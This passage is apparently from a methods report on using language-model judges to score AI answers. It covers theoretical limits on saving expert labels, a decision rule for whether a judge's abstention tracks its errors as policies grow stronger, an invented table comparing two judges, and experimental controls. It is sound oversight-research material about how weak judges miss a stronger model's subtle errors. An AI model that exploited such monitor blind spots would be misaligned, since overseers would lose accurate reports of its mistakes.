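Expert labels for 4,000 answers are expensive, but labeling a few and using the judge's raw marks for the rest is unsafe. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk is greatest when the judge and humans agree almost perfectly.

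Prediction-powered inference can remove the bias. The researcher averages the judge's marks over a large unlabelled set, uses a small labelled set to estimate the error in that average, and subtracts it. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, ICLR 2025) proves a limit on how many true labels such methods can save. If the judge is no more accurate than the policy it marks, and is right at least half the time, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many marks the judge supplies.

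In the first part of the proof, unlimited marks remove any uncertainty about the judge's average, but labels are still needed to estimate the part of correctness that the marks cannot predict. If ρ is the correlation between marks and true labels, that part accounts for a share 1 − ρ² of the original variance, so the number of labels needed falls to the same share at best. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no other unbiased method does better.

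The second part shows that at least half of the variance remains. The argument is shortest in their extension to judges that give probabilities:

- If a policy is right with probability b, the variance of its correctness is b(1 − b), which is less than 1 − b.
- Suppose the judge's mark implies that an answer has a probability r of being right. The remaining variance for that answer is r(1 − r).
- Someone who guessed "right" with probability r would be wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), exactly twice the remaining variance.
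- For a judge no more accurate than the policy, this guessing error averages at least 1 − b. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b) ÷ 2, which is more than half of b(1 − b).

The following example comes close to the limit. A policy gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge rejects all 50 wrong answers and 50 of the right ones, so the judge is also right 95% of the time. Every answer it accepts is right, but only half of those it rejects are wrong. The variance falls from 0.0475 to 0.025, so about 2,100 labels give the precision that would otherwise require 4,000. If an expert charges £10 per label, the cost falls from £40,000 to £21,000.

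Real savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, right-or-wrong marks saved more than half of the labels only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, it could in theory save up to three quarters of the labels, so the limit matters most for the most capable models in the series.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that accept a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range estimated from the labelled data. This reduced squared error by up to about 9%. Combining this with grouping answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, which is comparable to having about 40% more labels.

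These savings apply to estimates of the policy's accuracy, but an abstention experiment measures the judge, and the judge's own marks don't show which errors it missed. The experimenter also can't save labels by scoring a policy only on the answers the judge marked. Dorner and colleagues point out that this can bias the comparison if abstention depends on how well the policy performs. For the most capable policies in the series, the practical way to avoid the cost is to use questions with a reliable key and pay experts to check only the answers marked wrong.

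*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) suggests that a judge weaker than the tested model can still detect a change in it, because the judge's blind spots cancel when it scores the model before and after the change. This requires the blind spots to affect both versions equally, and Kaplan makes an exception for changes that fall entirely within them. A stronger model's less obvious mistakes may fall entirely within the judge's blind spots, so the experiment needs labels at every capability level.

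### A decision rule

The rule compares two changes between the weakest policy and the strongest, both measured on wrong answers. Forced error is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts when it must give a verdict. A judge that abstained exactly when its verdict would be wrong would have an abstention rate equal to its forced error, so the two should rise together. The difference is the shortfall:

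shortfall = rise in forced error − rise in abstention.

The experimenter also chooses a margin, the largest shortfall that would be tolerable in practice. Here it is 15 percentage points. If forced error does not rise by at least that much, the judge has lost too little accuracy to test the warning. Otherwise there are four possible results:

- **The warning follows error** if the whole interval for the shortfall lies between −15 and +15 points, and the share of wrong answers accepted without abstaining has clearly risen by less than 15 points.
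- **The warning diverges** if the whole interval lies above +15.
- **The judge abstains too much** if the whole interval lies below −15.
- **The result is undecided** in every other case.

A pass needs the extra condition because a judge could abstain more often on the errors it would have caught and still accept the rest. The fourth result prevents a small study from passing by default. Kaplan likewise fixes bounds on "no change" in advance, since failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

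The following data are **invented**. Two judges mark 200 wrong answers from each of five policies, one answer per question, using a threshold set on Policy 1. The last two rows for each judge also use that judge's results on right answers.

| Invented data | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's accuracy | 50% | 65% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| **Judge X** | | | | | |
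| Forced error on wrong answers | 30% | 38% | 48% | 58% | 66% |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 78% | 75% | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Abstention on wrong answers | 24% | 31% | 42% | 50% | 58% |
| Shortfall, in points | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answers accepted without abstaining | 14% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Abstention on right answers | 10% | 11% | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| Abstention on the policy's natural output | 17% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 17% |
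| **Judge Y** | | | | | |
| Forced error on wrong answers | 30% | 39% | 49% | 60% | 68% |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 78% | 78% | 79% | 80% | 82% |
| Abstention on wrong answers | 24% | 26% | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Shortfall, in points | 0 | 7 | 18 | 32 | 43 |
| Wrong answers accepted without abstaining | 14% | 21% | 31% | 44% | 55% |
| Abstention on right answers | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
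| Abstention on the policy's natural output | 17% | 16% | 12% | 9% | 9% |

With two judges, the experimenter can use 97.5% intervals to keep the chance of an error on either to at most about 5%. Treating the results for Policies 1 and 5 as independent gives Judge X's shortfall of 2 points an interval from −10 to +14, which lies within the margin. The share of wrong answers that Judge X accepted without abstaining rose by 6 points, with an interval from −2 to +14, so its warning follows error.

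Judge Y's shortfall is 43 points, with an interval from 31 to 55, so its warning diverges. On a chart, its forced error and confidence both rise while its abstention rate falls. The two judges lose almost the same amount of accuracy, so a study that measured only forced verdicts would hardly distinguish them.

A narrower margin requires more data. To fit Judge X's interval within 10 points instead of 15, the experimenter would need about 420 wrong answers per level. The strongest policy would have to give about 8,400 answers to produce that many. Pairing by question would probably reduce these numbers.

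Even with Judge X, an operator who saw only the total abstention rate would get no warning. That rate stays at 17% or 18% throughout because wrong answers become rarer. Passing the rule means only that the judge responds to errors it cannot assess.

### Controls

The judge should mark the policies' answers in random order, each in a fresh conversation and without the policy's name. If a hosted judge changes during the experiment, the change then affects every level equally. In Kaplan's null test, a useful addition, the experimenter collects two separate samples from the weakest policy and analyses them as if they came from different policies. The shortfall should be close to zero, and repeating the test several times shows how large a shortfall chance alone can produce.

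**Answers in one style.** A separate model rewrites every answer in the same format and at a similar length, and the judges mark the rewritten versions. If Judge Y's shortfall disappears, the stronger policies' polished writing probably caused it, but if the shortfall remains, the mistakes themselves are the more likely cause. Rewriting can repair a mistake or add one, so a program should confirm that the final answer is unchanged and a person should check the reasoning in a sample.

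**A stronger judge** marks the same answers under the same rules. If its forced error stays low while the weaker judges' forced error rises, the mistakes are detectable but the weaker judges can't find them. If its forced error rises too, the experimenter should check the labels first, because a capable judge that confidently accepts many "wrong" answers from the strongest policy may have found errors in the answer key.

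**Planted easy errors.** The experimenter takes correct answers from every policy and adds the same kinds of obvious mistake, such as a false sum in the last line. A judge that reads carefully should catch nearly all of them at every level. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a model accepted 31% of the most plausible wrong answers, 11% of easier ones and 2% of unrelated ones. Its average confidence that they were right fell from 0.31 to 0.12 and 0.06. If a judge catches fewer planted errors in a stronger policy's answers, it is probably checking polished or longer solutions less thoroughly, since the errors are equally difficult at every level. About 100 planted errors per level are enough. If the judge catches them all, the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.
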